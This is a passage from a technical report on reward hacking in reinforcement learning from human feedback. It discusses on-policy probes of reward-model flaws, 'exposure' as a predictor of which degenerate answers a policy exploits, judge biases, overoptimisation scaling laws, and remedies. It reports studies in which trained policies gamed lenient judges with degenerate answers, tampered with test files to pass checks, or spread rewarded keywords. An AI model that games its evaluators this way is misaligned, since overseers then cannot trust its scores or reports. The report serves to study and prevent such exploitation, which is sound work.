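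| InfoRM | 87.0% | 2.3 | 59% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 2.2 | 100% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 2.1 | 67% |

InfoRM did worse than the ordinary reward model on matched pairs, yet PPO on InfoRM ended with far less of the keyword. A developer who chose between them using the probe would have picked the wrong one. The on-policy gap predicted whether PPO would raise or lower the keyword's share for all four reward models, but not by how much. The gap's nearly equal size also fits the best-of-N results, where the keyword's share rose almost identically with the three robust models.

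InfoRM and RRM seem to have limited learning in general rather than specifically suppressing the keyword. Their policies reached win rates of 64% and 70%, respectively, against the starting policy, while WARM's passed 90%.

Hahm and colleagues also retrained the reward model over several rounds. In each round, they sampled the best policy so far on 2,560 new prompts, added GPT-4.1's rankings of its answers to the old preferences and trained a new reward model. They then restarted PPO from the original policy. The keyword spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth, when the win rate also improved more slowly.

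The makeup of the data explains why it took so long. The best policy used the keyword almost everywhere, so by the fifth round both answers had it in 64.52% of pairs, and such pairs carry no information about the keyword. The share of pairs where only the chosen answer had it, which taught the false lesson, fell from 41.21% to 16.88%. But the share where only the rejected answer had it, which could have corrected that lesson, also fell, from 0.12% to 0.04%.

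### Whether such correlations arise on their own

The main objection to these results is that Hahm and colleagues created the correlation themselves. They say that whether the effect emerges in standard training remains an open question. Their results with ordinary Qwen and Llama models suggest that it doesn't emerge for an arbitrary keyword. When SARM chose among those models' answers, the keyword's share fell slightly between N = 4 and N = 16, from 15.6% to 13.4% in one model and from 17.6% to 14.8% in the other.

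Features such as length, jargon and agreement, by contrast, tend to come with other things that affect the score. People usually rejected jargon in matched pairs. But Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from their reward models' training data, and where only one answer contained jargon, labellers had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The prompts and labellers differ between the two sets, and 54.4% is barely a majority, but jargon seems to come with something that people like.

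*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a correlation between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the author were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). Natural correlations like this one can reduce a flaw as well as increase it. A reward model that favours longer answers would tend to reduce this kind of sycophancy, and a penalty on length would tend to increase it.

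Reber and colleagues found that a simple comparison of labelled responses gave much larger effects for complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, and smaller ones for sentiment. Their responses came from existing datasets, not from a policy about to be trained, but the difference shows that much of a reward gap in ordinary text can come from other properties that occur with the feature. In the earlier tests with padded mathematics solutions, the apparent effect of length changed sign.

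This makes the required natural correlations likely for common stylistic flaws, but it doesn't show how often they are strong enough to outweigh a penalty that the reward model applies in matched pairs. A developer has to measure that for each policy and reward model.

### Running an on-policy probe

The responses to score should be sampled from the reference policy, several per prompt, using prompts from the set that training will use. The system prompt, temperature and length limit should match those in training. Rarer flaws require more samples. If the policy writes a flaw 5% of the time, 16 samples per prompt will include at least one flawed response for 56% of prompts, and 64 samples will for 96%.

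In their work on sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling 64 responses to each prompt under a system prompt that told the model to agree with the user, and 64 under one that told it to correct mistakes. This guarantees enough responses of both kinds. But the instructions also change the tone of the responses, as they point out, and a policy in training doesn't receive such instructions. Responses sampled without them are a better test when the flaw is common enough.

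The next step is to label each response as flawed or clean without looking at its score. A text search is enough for a keyword or a brand name, while Hahm and colleagues used a language model to recognise propaganda. Checking a sample of the labels by hand helps catch mistakes. Random mistakes pull the gap towards zero, but mistakes that depend on the quality of the response can distort it in either direction. For example, a judge that overlooks flattery in well-written answers will count some of the best flawed answers as clean, and the gap will look smaller than it is.

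Finding a flaw that nobody has named is harder. Hahm and colleagues sampled 512 responses to each prompt and tested whether they fell into two groups with different scores. The method flagged 50 of 200 prompts for their altered policy and 2 for an ordinary one. "Can you" was the most frequent two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, but it appeared in fewer than half of them.

Then compare the scores within each prompt. For prompt x, let gap_x be the mean score of the flawed responses minus that of the clean ones, and let p_x be the flawed share. The quantity that predicts the direction of training under weak pressure is

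average over all prompts of p_x(1 − p_x) · gap_x

Prompts with only one kind of response count as zero. Responses to the same prompt aren't independent, so a confidence interval should come from resampling whole prompts.

Pooling responses across prompts can give the wrong sign for a flaw's effect on the score. Suppose flawed responses score 4 and clean ones 5 on prompt A, while flawed responses score 0 and clean ones 1 on prompt B. The flaw lowers the score by one point on both prompts. But if the policy writes flawed responses 80% of the time on A and 20% of the time on B, the pooled mean is 3.2 for flawed responses and 1.8 for clean ones, so the flaw appears to raise the score by 1.4 points.

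This happens with real reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-tested a published method that adjusts scores to remove the effect of length. Across five reward models, on prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the correlations for the four newer models were all negative after the adjustment, and three were larger in size than before. The pooled figure suggested that the method had nearly removed the bias, but training a policy on the adjusted scores would have favoured shorter answers.

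If the on-policy probe and the matched pairs disagree, controlling for quality can show why. The most direct way is to take the policy's own flawed responses, remove the flaw by double rewriting and score the results. Reber and colleagues note that the effect of removing a feature from responses that have it can differ substantially from the effect of adding it to responses that don't. Pairs made by adding the flaw to clean responses therefore can't replace this step. If quality can be measured independently, for example by whether the final answer is correct, the designer can also compare flawed and clean responses of equal quality.

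If removing the flaw raises the score, the reward model penalises the flaw, and the positive gap comes from other features of the flawed responses. This happened in the worked example, where the flaw lowered the score by 0.5 and better quality raised it by 1. The gap would have been negative if the penalty had been above 1, or if the policy's clean answers had been as good as its flawed ones. If removing the flaw lowers the score, the reward model favours the flaw in the form the policy writes, and the original matched pairs probably contained a different form. The controlled comparison explains the gap, but the uncontrolled gap is still the one to use for prediction, because training doesn't control for quality.

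## Counting how often the policy produces the flaw and its alternative

A reward changes the policy only through responses that the policy samples. A flaw that the evaluator scores highly does no harm if the policy never produces it, and a flaw that the evaluator penalises can survive training if the policy produces it every time, because there is then no response without the flaw to reward. In both cases p(1 − p) is zero in the formula for weak optimisation pressure, so it is worth separately measuring p, the share of sampled responses that contain the flaw.

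### When every answer has the flaw

Suppose the policy samples eight answers to a prompt, and the reward model takes 0.5 points off any answer that flatters the user. If all eight flatter, every reward falls by 0.5, and so does the group mean. In GRPO, each answer's advantage is then the same as without the penalty. A penalty of 5 points would also cancel. The effect is much the same in PPO once its value model has learned to predict the lower reward.

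The penalty has an effect only if a group also contains a clean answer. If 1% of answers are clean, the chance that a group of eight includes at least one is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%.

| Clean share of answers | Groups of 8 with a clean answer | Groups of 64 with a clean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 96.2% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that when rewards take only two values and a share p of answers earns the higher one, a group of G answers produces no update with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. On Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 problems with measured solve rates, this happens in 44% of groups of eight. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in 28% to 45% of training batches, and neither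 the loss nor the accuracy curve revealed it. A reward model's scores are seldom exactly equal, so its groups still produce updates, but those updates reflect other differences between the answers, which makes the missing penalty even harder to notice.

When the policy does produce a clean answer, training can reinforce it strongly. If the eight rewards differ only by the penalty, a single clean answer has an advantage of √7 (about 2.6) and each flawed one has −0.38, whatever the size of the penalty. This may be why, in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a bonus of just 0.05 for declining to answer led a search agent to decline 99.9% of the time. In a group where every attempted answer is wrong and earns nothing, declining earns the highest reward, even at 0.05.

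Real answers also differ in quality, which weakens the training signal favouring clean answers. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the penalty for the flaw is 0.5, a lone clean answer in a group has an average advantage of only about 0.45. In roughly a third of such groups, it scores below the group mean, so the update makes it less likely.

Training can also make rare answers without the flaw rarer still, without penalising them. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability that a group of sampled answers leads to an update but contains none of a rare set of good answers. Suppose half of a policy's answers to a problem are correct, and 1% are both correct and free of the flaw. Then 92% of groups of eight contain right and wrong answers but no correct answer without the flaw. The update favours the correct answers in the group,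 all of which are flawed, so correct answers without the flaw can lose probability even while accuracy rises. In a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of the correct answers.

### When no answer has the flaw

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite case, in a policy trained on mathematics. Whenever a rule-based checker rejected the policy's answer, a language model judged it against a reference answer. The researchers also tested judges on degenerate answers, which contain no solution but which some judges mark as correct. For six kinds of degenerate answer, one judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted between 5% and 26%. Yet the 7-billion-parameter policy they trained with it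 showed no sign of exploiting this weakness.

They then fine-tuned the judge for the task, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. The fine-tuned judge accepted 11% to 35% of the degenerate answers. After about 450 iterations, the policy trained with this more accurate judge began to get its rewards by producing degenerate answers. The judge's scores rose sharply, while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy eventually collapsed.

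Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge, and warn against treating that judge as safe. The two judges' acceptance rates overlap, so a test of the judges alone doesn't clearly explain why only one run failed.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and call the product the pattern's exposure. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of times the pattern is rewarded in that step.

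For example, in a run with 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded 256 × 0.04 × 0.60 = 6.1 times per step. A pattern that the policy produces 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded 0.7 times per step. A test of the judge would rank the second pattern as the more serious flaw, but training reinforces the first about nine times as often.

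To test whether exposure predicts what a policy learns, the researchers needed patterns that their policy produced. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote only 19 degenerate answers on its own in 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, they would have earned less than 0.03 rewards per step.

The researchers therefore added degenerate answers to a short round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They started with 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers and replaced some of them with 14 kinds of degenerate answer. They made three versions of this set, rotating the shares so that each kind made up 0.3% of one version, 1.2% of another and 4.0% of the third. The judge's error rate for each kind stayed the same across the versions while the policy's rate of producing it changed, which separates the two factors.

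Four of the seven judges formed the core set: a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics, the two judges from Huang and colleagues' work, and xVerify, which almost never accepts a degenerate answer. The researchers used the other three, General-Verifier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to check whether the results held for new judges. On the policy's ordinary answers, the six judges they measured had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99.

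Each of the 36 main runs had 300 steps of GRPO with no KL penalty:

- 24 runs combined the four core judges with three fine-tuned policies and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy.
- 9 runs used the other three judges on hard problems.
- 3 control runs started from a policy whose fine-tuning set had no degenerate answers.

Every ten steps, the policy answered each of 100 held-out problems twice. A pattern counted as exploited once two consecutive checks showed a rise of at least 5 percentage points in the share of outputs that contained the pattern, were wrong and got past the judge.

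### Which pattern the policy exploited first

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. The table also gives the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Runs where it named the first exploited pattern | AUROC, core runs |
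|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's error rate on the pattern | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of producing the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | Does not rank patterns | 0.379 |

The AUROC for overall accuracy assumes that policies exploit less accurate judges more, so a value below 0.5 means that they exploited more accurate judges more in these runs. Exposure's AUROC is only slightly higher than the error rate's, probably because many patterns are easy to rule out when a judge hardly ever accepts them. Predicting which pattern will be exploited first is a harder test, and the error rate failed it half the time. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest error rate nor the highest production rate.

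Exposure also predicted when exploitation would start. The onset step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and each pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards by then. The fitted relation puts onset at about step 43 for the pattern with 6.1 rewards per step and about step 410 for the one with 0.7. The second estimate extrapolates beyond the data and falls well after the end of a 300-step run. In the main runs, exploitation did not start for any pattern below 1.92 rewards per step.

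The comparison that puzzled Huang and colleagues came out the same way. On hard problems, the policy exploited their fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one of three. The top exposure under the original judge was above 1.92 in that run and below 1.92 in the other two.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 of these runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 rewards per step did not become more common.

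The difference comes from the other responses in the group. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted response therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, where most other responses were accepted too. On average, training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts responses containing it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses.

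The judge's overall acceptance rate can reverse the ranking in the example above. Where the judge accepts 21% of all responses, both patterns gain, and the one with the higher exposure gains more. Where it accepts 64%, the pattern with a 60% acceptance rate does slightly worse than average and should fade, while the rarer one with 90% can still grow. Lyu and colleagues tried a score that replaces a pattern's acceptance rate with that rate minus the average for all responses, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect.

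Easy tasks don't protect against every flaw. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments that added a hidden bonus for one word to the reward for following instructions. The word spread faster when the instructions were trivially easy than when they were moderately hard. Unlike a degenerate answer, which replaces a correct one, the bonus word can be added to a response that already follows every instruction, and adding it is then the only way left to increase the reward.

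### Predictions made in advance, and later takeovers

Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In four of them, a rule rejected one pattern, as a developer might do after finding a flaw in a judge. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these four runs, while the judge's error rate predicted it in none. In the run where exposure failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the average response 26% of the time, so producing that pattern would have increased the reward only slightly. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

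The other six runs used fresh policies with only two kinds of degenerate answer in the fine-tuning set, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of it. In one run, the policy produced the first kind 2.1% of the time and the second 0.6%, and the judge accepted them 61% and 90% of the time. Their exposures were 3.3 and 1.4 rewards per step. Based on these exposures, the policy was predicted to start exploiting the first kind around step 82, with a window from 44 to 153, and it started at step 60. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which kind the policy would exploit, and the onset fell within the predicted window but before its middle.

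Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In three of these six runs, the other pattern took over later, although its starting exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance approaches the judge's acceptance rate for that pattern, so only a pattern the judge accepts more often can still gain. In all six runs of the study where a second pattern spread, the judge had a higher error rate on it than on the first. The judge's error rate is therefore a better guide to which pattern may come later, as long as the policy still samples that pattern. In one run, the policy had stopped sampling the other pattern, and the first one stayed in place.

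The results are strong but come from a narrow setting, with one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and 14 patterns the researchers already knew. In the main runs, degenerate answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, and the 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies. The six runs with two patterns partly address this objection, but nobody has yet shown that exposure predicts flaws that arise in ordinary training.

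### Judge biases that policies never found

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied open-ended tasks, where a judge scores each response against a written list of criteria. They added a known bias to the reward by having a second judge add 0.5 points to the normal score if it detected a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in eight settings, pairing each feature with each of two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions.

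| Rewarded feature | Onset on HealthBench | Onset on VerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrase | Step 68 | Never |
| Particular words | Step 91 | Step 116 |
| Three-part format | Never | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Step 460 | Step 478 |

The warm closing phrase was the first feature to increase sharply on medical questions, but it never did so on instruction following, though the bonus was the same. A test of the biased judge would not have predicted this difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited features were too rare in their domains for the policy to find them in time. They don't report how often the starting policy produced each feature, so this remains a hypothesis.

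Instructing a policy to produce a flaw can't replace counting how often it does so uninstructed. Qwen3-4B wrote in the warm tone 98.7% of the time when instructed to, but it never learned to do so for the bonus on VerInstruct. It used the three-part format only 66% of the time when instructed to, and that feature spread unusually slowly after its onset.

In the six settings where exploitation occurred, it generally began earlier for features that tended to occur in good responses than for those that tended to occur in bad ones. This is consistent with the role of the on-policy gap, although six runs are few. A larger bonus also led to earlier exploitation, but the effect was smaller than one might expect. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for particular words on HealthBench, and from step 316 to step 262 for the format on VerInstruct.

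### A low rate is not always safe

In Khalifa, Khan and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could pass a programming test either by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by tampering with the files. Successful tampering always earned the reward, so the evaluator's error rate was the same for every model. Only two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which contained tampering, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B started near zero and peaked at tampering rates of 80% to 90%, while Llama3.1-8B never learned to tamper.

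Prime Intellect also rewarded a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for using single words in stories about an ancient forest. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories at the start and reached half of them in 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 47.7% by step 100, when training stopped. The company concludes that a low starting rate only delays the rise of a rewarded behaviour, unless the rate is zero.

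That may be true of an unlimited run, but the lowest starting rates are very uncertain. The published rates all match whole numbers out of 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may rest on a single story, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

### How many samples to take

The samples from an on-policy probe also give an estimate of the flaw's rate, as long as no added instruction elicited the flaw. The precision depends mainly on the number of flawed responses found. With 30, the 95% margin of error is about ±36% of the estimate, and with 100 it is about ±20%. Finding 30 takes around 3,000 responses if the flaw's rate is 1%, and around 30,000 if it is 0.1%. The real margins are wider when the sample includes several responses per prompt.

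If none of n responses has the flaw, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples for each policy and set of problems, about 5% of the number in a training run. A pattern that never appeared therefore had a rate below 0.075% and an exposure of at most 0.19 rewards per step. That is a tenth of the lowest exposure at which any pattern became much more common in their main runs.

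The average rate of clean answers doesn't show how they are distributed across prompts. If every prompt has a 1% chance of a clean answer, 7.7% of groups of eight contain at least one. If 1% of prompts always get clean answers and the rest never do, the average is the same but no group contains both clean and flawed answers. It is simplest to sample in groups of the size that training will use and count how many contain both.

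The next step is to measure how often the evaluator accepts the flaw in the wording that the policy produces. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's acceptance rate for one specific degenerate answer could differ by up to 67 percentage points from the judge's average for answers of the same kind. The evaluator's acceptance rate for the policy's ordinary responses is also needed for comparison.

Some flaws are too rare to count. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to as many as a thousand times the number of prompts tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach. But both forecast what a finished model will do in use, and a policy keeps changing during training.

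EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* estimated how often a model produced rare exploits during fine-tuning. The method starts the model's reasoning with text that makes an exploit more likely, then corrects for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first checkpoint, it estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, but the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. Most early exploits followed ordinary-looking reasoning, which the starting texts didn't resemble. The trend in the estimates did predict which exploits would become common, but the test was easy because it mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data.

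### Why the count goes out of date

Even an accurate count describes only the policy that produced the samples. In EleutherAI's experiment, the measured exploit rate rose from 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 6.6% at the fifth and 61% at the last. That rise came from training on examples of exploits, not from rewards, so its speed is little evidence of how fast the rate would change in reinforcement learning. Rewards can also change the rate quickly. In the six runs with two patterns, the winning pattern was rewarded before its onset 2.1 to 3.4 times as often as its starting exposure implied, because each reward made it more common.

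The acceptance rate that a pattern has to exceed also changes with the policy's other responses, which could let patterns with low starting exposure become dominant later. A developer therefore has to repeat the count often during training. The onsets in those six runs came between steps 40 and 60, so a recount every 100 steps would have missed all of them.

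## Raising the optimisation pressure before full training

The reward gap on the reference policy's own responses shows whether weak optimisation pressure will make a flaw more or less common. This direction can reverse as the pressure increases towards that of full training. A developer can check for a reversal with little compute by reweighting responses already sampled and scored, running best-of-N with increasing N, or training for a few hundred steps.

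### A flaw that recedes and then spreads

In the exact formula of Shapira and colleagues, a flaw spreads when the average weight exp(r/β) of the flawed responses, m₁, exceeds that of the clean ones, m₀. As 1/β grows, these averages, called exponential moments, depend increasingly on the few highest scores.

Suppose every clean answer scores 0.5. Flawed answers score 0, except for 5% of them, which score 5. The flawed answers' mean score is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so the reward gap is −0.25, and the clean answer wins 95% of comparisons with a flawed one. Both figures suggest that training will reduce the flaw. The exponential moments are

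m₁ = 0.95 + 0.05 · exp(5/β)

m₀ = exp(0.5/β)

At 1/β = 0.25, m₁ is 1.125 and m₀ is 1.133, so the flaw is still rarer than before training. By 1/β = 0.30, m₁ has risen to 1.174 and m₀ to 1.162, so the flaw is more common than before training. The two moments are equal at a 1/β of about 0.27. If the reference policy writes flawed answers 20% of the time, the trained policy writes them at the following rates.

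| 1/β | Flawed share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% |
| 0.15 | 19.7% |
| 0.25 | 19.9% |
| 0.30 | 20.2% |
| 0.5 | 23.3% |
| 1 | 55.9% |
| 2 | 99.0% |

As optimisation pressure increases, the flaw's frequency falls slightly and then rises steeply. A trial at 1/β = 0.25 would show little change, but at 1/β = 1 the flaw would be the policy's usual behaviour.

The reversal can also go the other way, so that weak pressure makes a flaw more common and strong pressure removes it. This happens in Shapira and colleagues' own example, where all flawed answers score 1 and most clean ones score 0, but a few clean ones score very highly.

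An on-policy probe already contains the data for this calculation. Shapira and colleagues subtracted each prompt's average score but did not rescale the scores, so that 1/β had the same meaning for every prompt. They then compared the two moments for values of 1/β from 1 to 100. The sample size limits how reliable the calculation can be. The high-scoring flawed answers in the example above make up 1% of all answers, so a sample of 64 responses to a prompt has only a 47% chance of including at least one. At high pressure, a single response can also carry nearly all the weight. If the best response scores one point higher than the next and 1/β is 5, it counts 148 times as much, and the calculation does little more than select the best of the 64.

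### How fast the top scores take over

Zhang and colleagues calculated how much the top of the ranking matters, assuming that true quality and the reward model's scores are each spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the reference policy's responses. The reward model may put the responses in the wrong order, but such errors don't affect the KL distance, which depends only on β.

A reward model that orders the worse half of the responses correctly and exactly reverses the order of the better half would be right on 75% of random pairs, because it fails only when both responses come from the better half. The table applies Zhang and colleagues' formula to this case. KL distances are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

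| 1/β | KL distance | Responses from the top tenth by score | Mean true percentile, perfect reward model | Mean true percentile, better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 34% | 77 | 63 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 63% | 90 | 60 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 86% | 95 | 55 |

With the faulty reward model, quality rises at first because training removes the worst responses, then falls back towards its starting level. Zhang and colleagues also looked at the opposite fault, where a reward model ranks only the top tenth of responses correctly. This model comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL distances. Ranking accuracy over all pairs can therefore be higher for the worse of two reward models.

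### Errors in places nobody measured

Developers fit and probe a reward model on one set of responses, but training then moves the policy towards different ones. Because of this distribution shift, the reward model's errors on the new responses are unmeasured.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments show how large the difference can be. Their reward came from a language model that applied written criteria to each answer, and they used GPT-4.1's preferences as a stand-in for the true ones. The initial criteria agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66.2% of pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B-Base, the policy they were about to train, but on only 40.3% of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Ties counted as errors, so many of the errors may have been ties between two good answers rather than wrong rankings. In long GRPO runs on medical and financial questions, policies trained with these criteria peaked early and then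 declined rapidly.

Theorists state the problem in terms of regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy under the true reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a reward model can have a small training error and still produce a policy with high regret. Training error is an average over the training data, so a rare response adds almost nothing to it, even if its score is badly wrong. The policy can still learn to produce that response.

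A theorem by Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, separates the two quantities involved. Let h be the true reward and r the reward model after the developer has corrected it with some expert labels. In this report's notation,

regret ≤ (1/2β) · C · Var(h − r)

Regret here means the loss in the KL-penalised objective, with h as the reward. The variance is the remaining error on the kind of responses the experts labelled. C measures coverage, as the largest factor by which the trained policy, or any policy on a path between it and the ideal one, produces some response more often than it appears in the labelled set.

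If β = 1 and the variance is 0.02, the bound is 0.01 when C is 1 and 5 when C is 500. The error on the labelled responses is the same in both cases. A large bound doesn't prove that regret is large, but Dandapanthula and colleagues give a simple case where regret is large. A policy nearly always writes a good answer, with a true reward of 0, and occasionally a bad one, with a true reward of −1. The reward model scores the good answer 0 and bad answers above 0.

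Suppose that before training, the policy writes a bad answer once in every thousand responses, and the reward model scores those bad answers 1. The reward model is exactly right on the other 99.9% of responses. After training with β = 0.1, the policy writes a bad answer 96% of the time.

Adding more labels on the same policy's responses corrects a reward model slowly. Suppose bad answers take 100 equally likely forms and each label corrects the reward model only on the form it is attached to. By Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem, even 71,000 labels on the reference policy's responses would, with 95% probability, leave enough errors for a strongly optimised policy to exploit. About 1,500 labels would correct every form if the responses came from their proposed distribution, which starts from the policy that the uncorrected reward model would produce and gives extra weight to that policy's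 rarer responses. Real reward models generalise from one label to similar responses, so the true difference should be smaller. In their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, labels from this distribution reduced the exploitation of reward-model errors, but labels on the reference policy's responses did not.

For the same reason, responses that win best-of-N or come from a partly trained policy are better material for a probe than the reference policy's typical responses.

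### Curves of reward against distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole course of this failure. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised against a smaller model, with best-of-N or PPO, and graded the results with the gold model.

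The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL distance, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model, the gold score followed

best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

PPO: d · (a − b·log d)

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that value, which is four times the KL distance. If the gold score peaks at 2 nats, the gain is gone at 8 nats. PPO's curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held for N up to 60,000.

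Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true reward to unfamiliar text. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this held throughout its training data, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data. Random noise alone can't explain the decline. If a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward, so the true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

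PPO also needed much more KL distance than best-of-N to reach a given gold score, both before and after the peak. KL distance is therefore a poor way to compare the pressure that different methods apply. The curves for the two methods look more alike when plotted against the smaller reward model's score.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation under PPO also fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline in win rate.

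Later work added the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and N up to 8,192. In their theory, the gain from M comparisons at KL distance K is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

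where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't add to the guaranteed maximum, and it risks fitting the reward model's errors. Ten times as much data extends the useful distance by only about 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and reweighted samples but didn't train any policies. The highest gold score in their experiments grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest reward model, log M fit almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

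These curves all plot average quality, which can rise while a particular flaw spreads. In the earlier example where the policy's better answers happened to be flawed, training raised average quality from 1.4 to 1.83 and the share of flawed answers from 40% to 83%. The peak of an overoptimisation curve therefore doesn't show when a given flaw starts to grow, so a developer has to measure the flaw's rate separately.

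### Correcting the reward model along the way

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. If the constants in Gao and colleagues' PPO formula stay the same from round to round, splitting a run into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69·b·d, while going from four to five adds 0.22·b·d. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that Wolf and colleagues found a similar pattern, with retraining slowing overoptimisation but each round helping less.

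Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get the benefit without new labels. A reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere has to make compromises, and the best compromise for the starting policy's responses differs from the best one for a later policy's. More data of the original kind can't fix this. Their method retrains the reward model on the old pairs but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. Each pair's weight is

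[π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x)] / [π₁(y₁|x) · π₁(y₂|x)]

where π is the current policy and π₁ the one that wrote the pair. After each retraining, the KL penalty also measures distance from the current policy instead of the original one.

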